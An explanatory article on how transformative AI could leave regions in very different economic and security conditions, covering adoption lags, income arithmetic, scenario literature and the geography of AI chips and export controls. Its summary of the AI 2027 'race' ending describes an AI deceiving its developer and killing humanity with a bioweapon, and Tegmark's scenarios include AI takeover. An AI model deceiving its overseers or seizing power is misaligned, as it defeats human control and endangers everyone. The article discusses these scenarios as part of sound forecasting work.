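# Geographically uneven aftermaths of transformative AI

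## What is an uneven aftermath of transformative AI?

An uneven aftermath of transformative AI is a future in which AI leaves different parts of the world in very different conditions. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Research on the subject draws on development economics, which studies why some countries grow rich and others stay poor, and on newer work about AI's long-run effects.

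Suppose that, some decades after transformative AI arrives, the world contains three regions. In the first, machines do nearly all the work, from drafting contracts to laying bricks, and residents live on investment income and public payments. In the second, people have a good AI doctor and an AI tutor on their phones, but they still farm, build and trade much as their parents did, for similar pay. In the third, attackers used AI to bring down the power grid and the banks, the government fell, and nobody has rebuilt any of them. This world is a patchwork outcome, meaning that its regions have ended up in different kinds of state and no single word, such as "abundance" or "collapse", describes them all.

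### The basic terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Because that definition leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed one, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks involved in most of the world's full-time jobs, or in jobs that account for more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of a human worker. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

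In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history because readers kept underestimating the scale of change he had in mind. The Industrial Revolution affected these measures far more than the Black Death, the world wars or the later waves of industrial change did. People who call AI a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller.

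These definitions don't require the change to happen everywhere. Karnofsky's test about jobs and wages concerns what AI systems can do, so they could pass it before most of the world's employers had bought them. The wage half of the test is even less demanding, because rich countries pay a large part of the world's wages. AI could get most of the way to that threshold by being able to do the work of a minority of the world's workers.

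Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do. Some economists include only mental work in the definition. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, defines AGI by intellectual tasks and separately assumes that robots able to do any physical job will follow soon after. AI could also be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that speeds up science enormously by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but lacks many other human abilities.

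A frontier economy is one that develops or adopts the most advanced technology first, and the economies behind it are followers. Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models, and countries hold very unequal amounts of it. Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology by trade, copying, hiring, teaching or theft.

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's productive use in a frontier economy and its equal use elsewhere. If hospitals in a frontier economy hand half their diagnoses to AI in 2030, and hospitals in another country reach the same half in 2042, the lag is twelve years. Economists often use the phrase more narrowly. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measure how far the newest version of a technology in use in a country trails the newest version in the world,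 and they treat the amount of use as a separate quantity, the intensity. On a graph of use over time, a longer lag shifts a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity shifts it down. The fuller measure, which asks how many years ago the United States used a technology as heavily as a given country does today, goes by the name "usage lag" in the work of Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

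How unevenly AI has spread depends on the measure. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports that generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, so measured by first arrival there was almost no lag. But *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) argues that a technology can spread widely without bringing productivity in poor countries any closer to that in rich ones, and that the capacity to put new knowledge to work matters more than access to AI. The farmer with an AI tutor on the phone lives in a place that AI has reached but not transformed.

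### Timing, destination and harm

Unevenness in timing means that every region goes through the same change, but some later than others. The little-changed region in the example would then be where the automated region was some years earlier. The delay may still do great harm, since people live and die in the interval. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) argues that even a temporary gap matters. In its central scenario, the frontier takes about fifteen years to automate, and billions of people elsewhere spend those years on lower incomes than faster adoption would have given them, even if the gap closes afterwards. Lateness also has some advantages, since a government that automates late can see which policies failed elsewhere.

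Unevenness in destination means that regions settle into different states, and waiting does not bring them together. Korinek's account of economic history gives an exact way to say what a different state would be. He writes the output of an industrial economy as

Y = A F(K, L)

where A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is human labour. Firms can add capital, but they cannot manufacture people, so labour is the bottleneck and wages climb as technology improves. With AGI and capable robots the equation becomes

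Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M is the stock of machines that can do a person's work. L and M simply add up, so a machine can stand in for a worker, and firms can build as many machines as pay their way. Labour stops being the bottleneck. Output can soar while wages fall, and people's incomes come to depend on who owns the machines and what the state hands out.

Korinek presents the two equations as describing successive ages, but in a patchwork world they would hold at the same time in different places. A government in the industrial region could still correctly tell young people that schooling and hard work raise their pay, but that advice would be nearly useless across the border.

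It would be hard to tell from the first years of data whether a lagging region will catch up or stay behind, because another region races ahead early on in both cases. Coefficient Giving describes several ways the same early lag could continue. In one, the growth boost at the frontier fades and followers catch up. In another, growth stays high everywhere and the income gap stops changing.

Unevenness in harm means that AI damages some regions and spares others. It needs separate treatment because a region can be harmed without having adopted AI. Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), distinguishes a capability gap (who gains from AI) from a vulnerability gap (who lacks protection against its effects). Rich countries can pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs. Viet Nam and the Philippines, in his example, could lose jobs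 in exposed sectors without the public money to reduce the harm.

Attacks and misuse could follow a similar pattern. *Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations?* argues that states at the frontier may harden their own hospitals, grids and networks, and that companies may then release powerful models because of those defences. The same models would reach countries without such defences. Grid failures also last longer where electrical engineers are scarce. The essay presents this argument as tentative and acknowledges that, in some very poor regions, hardly anyone may have the skills to misuse the models.

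Not every kind of harm is worse in poorer countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that jobs in high-income countries face more than three times the risk of automation by generative AI that jobs in low- and middle-income countries do. If mass unemployment turns out to be the main damage, the frontier could be hit hardest, at least at first, though it would also have more money to respond.

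### Where the lines run

Discussions of uneven AI usually compare countries, partly because governments collect statistics by country, but the main divisions may not follow national borders. UNDP's summary of the work behind Schellekens's presentation, also titled *The Next Great Divergence*, warns that AI can widen gaps within nations as well as between them. For example, a capital city might automate while the provinces stay as they were.

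National averages would hide this unevenness. If a tenth of a country's people lived in an automated city on $200,000 a year and the rest lived in the countryside on $5,000, the average income would be $24,500. The country would look fairly prosperous, even though nobody in it had an income close to the average.

A line can also surround an enclave, a small territory whose rules, capital or technology differ greatly from those around it. An example would be a coastal zone of robot factories that has its own courts and power supply, belongs to people living abroad, and is closed to people living nearby.

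Where a gap falls affects who can narrow it. Korinek points out that national governments have ways to compensate people who lose from a new technology, but no established institution moves money between countries on a large scale. In principle, a single government can use taxes to narrow a gap between a city and its countryside, while narrowing a gap between two countries depends on diplomacy and charity. If the gap is between an enclave and the rest of its host country, the government's ability to narrow it depends on whether it has kept the power to tax the enclave.

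### Ratios and absolute gaps

Claims that countries are "catching up" or "falling behind" often rest on different measurements. The income ratio is the richer country's average income divided by the poorer one's. The absolute gap is the difference between those incomes in dollars. Economists normally use "divergence" to mean a rising ratio and "convergence" to mean a falling one. Comin and Mestieri report that the ratio of average income in Western countries to that in the rest of the world rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000, a widening known as the Great Divergence.

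Suppose that one country has an average income of $50,000 and another has $5,000. The ratio is 10 and the gap is $45,000. If both incomes grow at 2 percent a year, they double in 35 years, to $100,000 and $10,000. The ratio is still 10, but the gap has doubled to $90,000. It would be accurate to say either that the poor country kept pace or that it fell another $45,000 behind.

To keep the dollar gap from growing, the poor country's growth rate has to be as many times higher than the rich country's as the rich country's income per person is than its own. If the rich country has 10 times the income per person and grows at 2 percent, the poor country has to grow 20 percent in the first year. *Low-Income Countries are Falling Behind* notes that growth of 2.5 percent in the United States adds about $1,800 a year per person, and that Sierra Leone would need to more than double its economy to match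 that gain in dollars.

The two measures can move in opposite directions for decades. If the poor country in the example grows at 5 percent a year and the rich one at 2 percent, the ratio falls from the start, which economists would call convergence. But the absolute gap widens for about 48 years, to roughly $77,000, before it shrinks.

Which measure to use depends on the question. The ratio is better for judging whether a poor country's economy is closing in on the frontier. The absolute gap is closer to what matters when people from both countries bid for the same scarce things, such as land, fuel or a good surgeon's time. Neither measure shows whether the poor country's people are better off than they were, as they clearly are in this example.

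Ratios also show the difference between timing and destination. If a country always trails a steadily growing frontier by ten years, the ratio of frontier income to its own stays constant, at a level that depends on how fast the frontier grows. The ratio is about 1.2 at 2 percent growth and about 2.6 at 10 percent, so faster growth leaves the country much poorer relative to the frontier even though its lag is still ten years.

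If regions are heading for different long-run outcomes, the income ratio between them may never stabilise. Korinek summarises scenarios that he built with the economist Donghyun Suh. In one, people keep some tasks indefinitely and output grows at about 2 percent a year. In another, machines take over every task and growth settles at 18 percent. Each scenario describes a single economy, so comparing them only illustrates how regions might diverge. But if two regions did follow those paths, the income ratio between them would double roughly every five years for as long as both paths lasted.

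### The starting position in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems can carry out complex tasks on their own, whereas a few years earlier they mainly made predictions or produced text and images. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes this shift and notes that a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models. AI has not yet changed any economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

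*What Will AI Do to Global Inequality?* contrasts the World Bank, which calls AI a lifeline for developing countries, with UNDP, which warns of a new era of divergence. The two differ partly in tone, since the World Bank also says that AI could widen the gaps between countries if governments fail to act, and UNDP says that divergence is not inevitable.

The size of the change that forecasts are based on matters more here. UNDP estimates that AI, once in wide use, could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth. Most governments would welcome that, but it is a much smaller change than machines taking over every task, and a forecast based on the smaller change may be a poor guide to the larger one.

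## Why do most long-term AI scenarios give the whole world one outcome?

The World Bank and UNDP write about countries, so their forecasts can show AI helping one country and harming another. Writing about AI's longer-term future usually uses a single-outcome framing, which describes the result of advanced AI as one state of the whole world. Some reasons for this framing are arguments that the world really would end up in one state. Others are habits that make scenarios easier to write but aren't evidence about the future.

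### The framing in well-known texts

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and severity. He reserved "existential" for global risks that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A disaster that ruined one continent would not count unless it also ruined everyone else's long-term prospects.

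The informal term "p(doom)" also applies to the whole world. It means the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity, usually extinction or a permanent loss of control. People normally give it as a single percentage, so it is hard to express the view that AI will ruin two regions and enrich a third.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the name "singleton" to a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can stop any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any person) or even a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

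The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) offers a much wider range of futures in its twelve "aftermath" scenarios, but nearly all of them are still global. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or two. In "benevolent dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules that most people welcome. In "conquerors", AI gets rid of humanity, and in "zookeeper" it keeps some people alive in conditions they hate. In "reversion", society returns to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. The real Amish live in small communities inside an industrial country, but this scenario extends a way of life like theirs to the whole world.

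*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 as "one of many possible futures", has two endings, and in both of them all of humanity shares one fate. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps building more powerful AI despite signs that the AI is deceiving it, and the AI eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain's leaders and government officials build a superintelligence that is loyal to them. This group holds power over the fate of humanity, uses it largely well, and releases the AI to the public, which brings rapid growth and prosperity.

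### How closely would regions' fates be linked?

A simple calculation illustrates the assumption behind these texts. Suppose that three regions each face a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and that the risks are independent, meaning a catastrophe in one region doesn't change the chance of one in the others. The chance that all three escape is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the chance that at least one has a catastrophe is 27.1 percent. The chance that all three do is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

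If the risks are perfectly correlated, the regions fail together or not at all, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all three fail are both 10 percent. The expected number of failures is 0.3 whether or not the risks are correlated, because it depends only on each region's own risk.

Reality could lie between these cases. For example, there could be a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that strikes every region, plus an independent risk in each region that brings its total to 10 percent. The risks could also be mutually exclusive, as they would be if a contest between the three regions could ruin at most one of them.

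| How the three risks are related | At least one region fails | All three fail | Some fail and others survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Half shared, half independent | 19.2% | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| Independent | 27.1% | 0.1% | 27.0% |
| Mutually exclusive | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The last column gives the probability of a patchwork outcome, which is zero only in the first row. Treating the world as having a single outcome therefore assumes perfect correlation, usually implicitly. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes, with "becomes rich" in place of "fails".

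The table also shows that a p(doom) of 10 percent can be ambiguous. If it means the chance of catastrophe in a typical region, every row fits it, yet the chance of losing all three regions ranges from zero to 10 percent across the rows. A forecaster can remove the ambiguity by naming the event, such as the death of every human, but a probability for that event leaves out every catastrophe with survivors.

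### Arguments for a single outcome

Human extinction is global by definition, so anyone asking only about extinction is right to give one answer for the world. But this argument does not show that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and it does not apply to scenarios in which people survive.

Some attempts to prevent superintelligence would also have to be global. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. The ban would fail if even one capable country continued that research. But countries that all obeyed the ban could still differ greatly in wealth and freedom.

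A broader argument is that the leader in AI might end up controlling everything. Bostrom reasoned that an agency with a large enough technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. *AI 2027* predicts that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, leaving its rivals to fight, make a deal or effectively surrender. Tegmark thinks a rapid rise of AI from human level to far beyond it would probably lead to one world power, whereas a rise lasting years or decades would make a balance among many powers more likely.

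Even if the leader did gain control of the world, regions could still live in very different conditions, so the argument about control supports a single decision-maker much better than it supports a single outcome. In 1900 the government in London ruled both Manchester and Bengal, whose living standards were far apart. Bostrom points out that a singleton need not be uniform, and that a good one might deliberately keep regional diversity to protect against its own mistakes. He also describes a state or elite group that uses a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources, and notes that such a group might become a singleton. The world it ruled would be extremely unequal.

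AI systems also cross borders easily. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored in files that people can copy. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of the leading American model. If many countries run copies of the same model, a hidden flaw in it could cause failures in all of them at about the same time, and a model that helps attackers in one place can help them anywhere. This is a reason to expect correlated risks, though how far the harm would spread depends on its route and on each region's defences.

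The ease of copying AI could make its dangers more correlated across regions than its benefits. Someone who copies a model's weights does not also get the data centres, power stations and robots needed to transform an economy. An attacker might do great damage with a few rented machines, while a government that wanted to automate its factories would need a vast number of them.

The last substantive argument is about lock-in, the idea that whatever values or institutions prevail when AI becomes powerful might last indefinitely. Bostrom thought that a singleton with strong surveillance and mind-control technology might be able to prevent internal challenges forever, and he summarized the danger of a singleton as "All the eggs are in one basket." In a divided world, by contrast, if a state adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, foreign technology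 may seep in, and its reformers can point to better-run countries.

Lock-in makes an outcome last without necessarily making it the same everywhere. If AI surveillance can keep a world government in power, it can presumably keep a national government in power too. Ten governments could then lock in ten different systems. If each could also seal its borders, the escape routes on Bostrom's list would be much weaker, and the differences between countries would be permanent.

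### Habits of scenario writing

A single outcome is much easier to describe and model. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate what happens by 2030 if AI takes over a growing share of mental work. AI makes GDP in 2030 higher than it would otherwise be by 1.6 percent in their "modest" scenario, 8.3 percent in the "substantial" one and 32 percent in the "extreme" one. All three scenarios describe a single economy, and the paper leaves differences between regions to future versions.

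Those differences could matter a great deal, because AI in the model directly affects only office, sales, professional and management work, which is scarcer in poorer countries. But to add a second economy, the modellers would have to make further assumptions about trade, investment, migration and how fast technology spreads, and they would have little evidence for some of these.

The number of possible outcomes also grows quickly with the number of regions. If each region can end up transformed, untouched or ruined, three regions have 27 possible combinations and ten have 59,049. Even if it matters only how many regions are in each state, ten regions have 66 combinations. That is still too many to write up in detail, so a scenario writer has to leave out nearly all of them. The three in which every region ends up in the same state are the easiest to explain to readers.

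This is a good reason to start with one economy or one story, but not to think that the real world will be equally simple.

Many of the best-known scenarios also come from the United States, where companies build many of the most advanced models. In the summary of *AI 2027*, the United States and China make all the important decisions, and the only other country named is Taiwan, as a source of smuggled chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, published a framework for analysing how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Writers in a country that leads AI development naturally ask what AI will do in the leading countries, and they can easily treat the answer as the future of the whole world.

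Analysts outside the United States and China sometimes ask about other countries. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a 2025 Canadian workshop, includes among AI's risks the relative economic and military decline of some nations because of slow or inadequate adoption. But such analysts do not always describe different outcomes for different places. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European institute, organises its scenarios around how AI itself develops. In one, "Plateau", AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. The question writers ask seems to matter at least as much as where they live, because asking how far the technology will go encourages a single answer for the whole world.

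### Scenarios that allow different outcomes

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which many powers, human or machine, compete after advanced AI arrives. He asked whether wages would fall below what people need to live on, and whether people could live on income from capital instead. He also considered whether a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level, might still form later. The chapter mostly discusses the economy as a whole and does not compare regions.

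Geography matters more in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world of "ems", software copies of particular human brains that can do human work. Most ems live in a few very dense cities because they think so fast that even short communication delays slow them down. The em economy doubles in size about every month. Ordinary humans live elsewhere, and those who own a share of the em economy can retire on the proceeds. The way the technology works therefore leads to very different conditions in the cities and the areas around them.

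One of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, "libertarian utopia", is also a patchwork, with three kinds of zones. Machine zones contain robot-run factories and computing facilities but no biological life. In mixed zones, people live alongside robots, uploaded minds and human-machine hybrids. In human-only zones, life resembles today's but with little poverty and cures for most diseases. Human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on not to let their land be sold to non-humans, and the AIs respect private property. Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last, because the smartest AI might take over or the machines might stop respecting the property of people they do not need.

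RAND, an American research organisation, set out eight scenarios about AGI and the world order in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario combines one of two development paths, in which one actor leads or several race closely, with one of four outcomes, in which AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development. The researchers tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews with AI and geopolitics experts. They picked the outcomes with the largest effects rather than the most probable ones.

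Some of these scenarios describe very different conditions in different countries. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China prospers and sells surveillance technology across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while the United States suffers high unemployment and civil unrest. In "The New '90s", the rest of the world trails the United States by more than a year in creating AGI and by several years in using it. But the scenarios are mainly about national power, especially that of the United States. Pavel and colleagues also mention the possibility that the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world, but they don't give it a scenario, reasoning that such gains often favour one side. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and that possibility might matter more to them than which of the two becomes more powerful.

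In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, formerly US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat the ease of catching up as a separate question. They describe eight worlds based on three questions with two answers each: whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Copying is easy if rivals can steal weights or train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, and hard if the frontier depends on hardware, infrastructure and expertise that nobody can download. Whether copying is easy or hard, they write, the open questions about AI's spread are "how quickly, to whom, and on what terms."

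Different answers lead to different geographic outcomes. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is not racing, the United States is the only country at the frontier. The essay recommends that Washington then give allies secure access and prevent uncontrolled spread, which could divide the world along alliance lines. If copying is easy and China is racing, superintelligence spreads widely, and a country's safety depends more on how well it has protected its networks, infrastructure and public health.

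These worlds are tools for planning American strategy, and the catching-up question is mainly about who can build frontier AI. A country that fails to build it could still grow rich by using it. In another *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) give more attention to the countries outside the contest. They expect the United States and China to control AI's future and warn that competition between the two could leave most other countries behind.

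## Do chips, data centres and electricity decide which places AI transforms?

Sullivan and Feldman ask how easily rivals can copy AI. That depends partly on physical resources, because copied weights are useless without specialised chips, a data centre and electricity. A few places dominate the supply of chips, while data centres and power stations could be built almost anywhere.

### The supply chain

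American companies design most AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Design needs engineers rather than factories, so it could spread to other countries more easily than manufacturing. But Nvidia's mature software keeps its chips working closer to full speed than those of newer rivals.

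Manufacturers use lithography machines to print the designs onto silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. Export controls keep those machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

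That process belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Taiwan has 70 percent of the world semiconductor manufacturing market, according to figures from the credit insurer Allianz Trade in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Taiwan is even more dominant in leading AI chips, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC. The company has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but a new plant takes years to build and needs experienced staff and many specialised suppliers.

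An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Memory now accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has run into all of these limits. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's output, measured in computing power, will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Memory is the tightest constraint. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's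 through 2028. Even last year's leading Huawei chip contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

These comparisons rest on the chips' stated speeds, and Huawei does better on some other measures. It connects 384 chips into a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei's newest chip may move as much data per dollar as Nvidia's. But Huawei is still far behind despite its wealth, large home market and strong government support, and few countries could hope to do better on their own.

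Data centres are much easier to build in new places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes how developers can turn empty land into a working site in under two years, if they have chips, power, cooling and permission to build. AI computing worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, roughly as much as New York State. Sending data across an ocean is far cheaper than sending electricity across one, so developers often build where power is available.

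### How much compute does each country have?

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries combined. Per person, the United States has about 30 times as much of this compute as China and 75 times as much as those other countries.

The estimate summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with data on domestic production. Most AI chips cross a border on the way from factory to data centre, so customs offices usually record them. The production data cover chips that never leave the country where they were made, such as many of Huawei's.

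Customs records also have weaknesses, because they put AI servers and ordinary ones in the same category and countries record trade differently. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China may record an import from Taiwan because the server was made there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. An analyst who used only Taiwan's records would put many of those machines in the wrong country.

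Other published shares measure different things:

| What the figure measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute owned by five American companies, end of 2025 | 71% | – |
| Number of data centres of all kinds | 45% | – |

The cluster figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used a database of large computing facilities. Such a database misses chips that companies spread over many small sites or keep secret. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Even so, China's share is higher in the cluster data than in the customs estimate. The two estimates have different dates, and the database also misses facilities in other countries, so its percentages could be too high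 or too low.

The 71 percent figure is the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI calculated Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It's close to the customs figure largely by coincidence, because these companies have data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. The owners also don't use all of their chips themselves. Epoch AI points out that most developers of frontier models rent the chips they use.

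Counting data centres is the least informative method, because a bank's server room counts as much as a site the size of a power station. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, would count the same as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, despite having about 7 percent of its computing capacity.

A country's share of existing chips can also differ greatly from its share of new ones. The total computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the past year's sales make up about 60 percent of all the AI compute ever sold. If a country had 10 percent of the total but received only 2 percent of the next year's sales, its share would fall to about 5 percent. National shares of compute are therefore much less stable than shares of land or oil, and a country that cannot buy new chips soon loses most of its share.

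### How do export controls work?

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before they send certain goods to certain places or customers, or for certain uses. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology or software, so TSMC has to follow American chip controls even for chips that never pass through the United States.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed course several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 it said it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States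 had ever approved for sale there.

But few H200s reached Chinese users. An American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November, about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Together, those chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing was reluctant to become more dependent on American technology.

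Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal until a rule restricting it took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, explains that sellers need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Because the test is where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

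Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They already have their current chips, so the main threat is that they won't be able to buy the next generation.

The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary judged these five countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. The government is accepting comments until January 2027 and could still revise the details.

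Under the rule, Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Chips are also smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates the total smuggled through 2025 at the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. That excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) includes those and puts the smuggled and rented share at almost half.

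The estimates vary widely because there is little direct evidence. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but they were worth only about $13.4 million in total. Larger estimates depend on indirect evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though ordinary servers that reached China through a third country could account for some of it.

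Despite the leaks, the controls seem to have kept China's share of compute well below what it would have been if its companies could have bought chips freely. Those companies have still built models that people use around the world.

### Does it matter where the chips are?

An accountant in Jakarta might use a Chinese AI model that runs in Malaysia, on Nvidia chips owned by an American cloud company. Nvidia made a profit when it sold the chips, and the cloud company earns rent on them. Malaysia gets construction work, electricity sales, a few permanent jobs and some tax. The accountant finishes the day's work by lunchtime, and would still do so if the chips were in Ohio.

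Arrangements like this are already common. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. For most office work, a country needs a good internet connection and enough money to pay for AI, but not a data centre, though the location of the chips still matters in other ways.

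The owners of scarce technology take much of the profit from AI, and they can often choose where to report it. Places that host data centres can tax land, buildings and electricity more reliably than profits, because these can't be moved to a tax haven. Making the hardware usually pays better than hosting it, but carries more risk. AI-related goods make up 74 percent of Taiwan's exports and 43 percent of Malaysia's, according to Allianz Trade, so a fall in demand would hit both countries hard.

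A data centre's location also affects who has legal control over it. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, order it to stop serving someone or, in an emergency, seize it. In 2024 Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped the chips that large cloud companies offer for rent. They divided the world into a "Compute North" that hosts chips suited to developing AI, a "Compute South" whose chips are better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts" that host none. They argued that governments with compute on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI. A country in the Compute South, for example, might regulate how companies use a model but have little say in how they build it.

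Hosting a data centre doesn't give a government sole control over it. Malaysia can regulate a data centre in Johor, but the United States can also regulate it by deciding whether it may buy more chips.

When computing capacity is short, remote users normally compete on price, which favours rich countries, but governments can also put their own citizens first. The United States already does this with chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, anyone who wants a licence to sell H200s to China has to show that American customers won't lose capacity. A government could do the same with computing time during a shortage or a war, and a country with no data centres of its own would have little to bargain with unless allies had agreed to share theirs.

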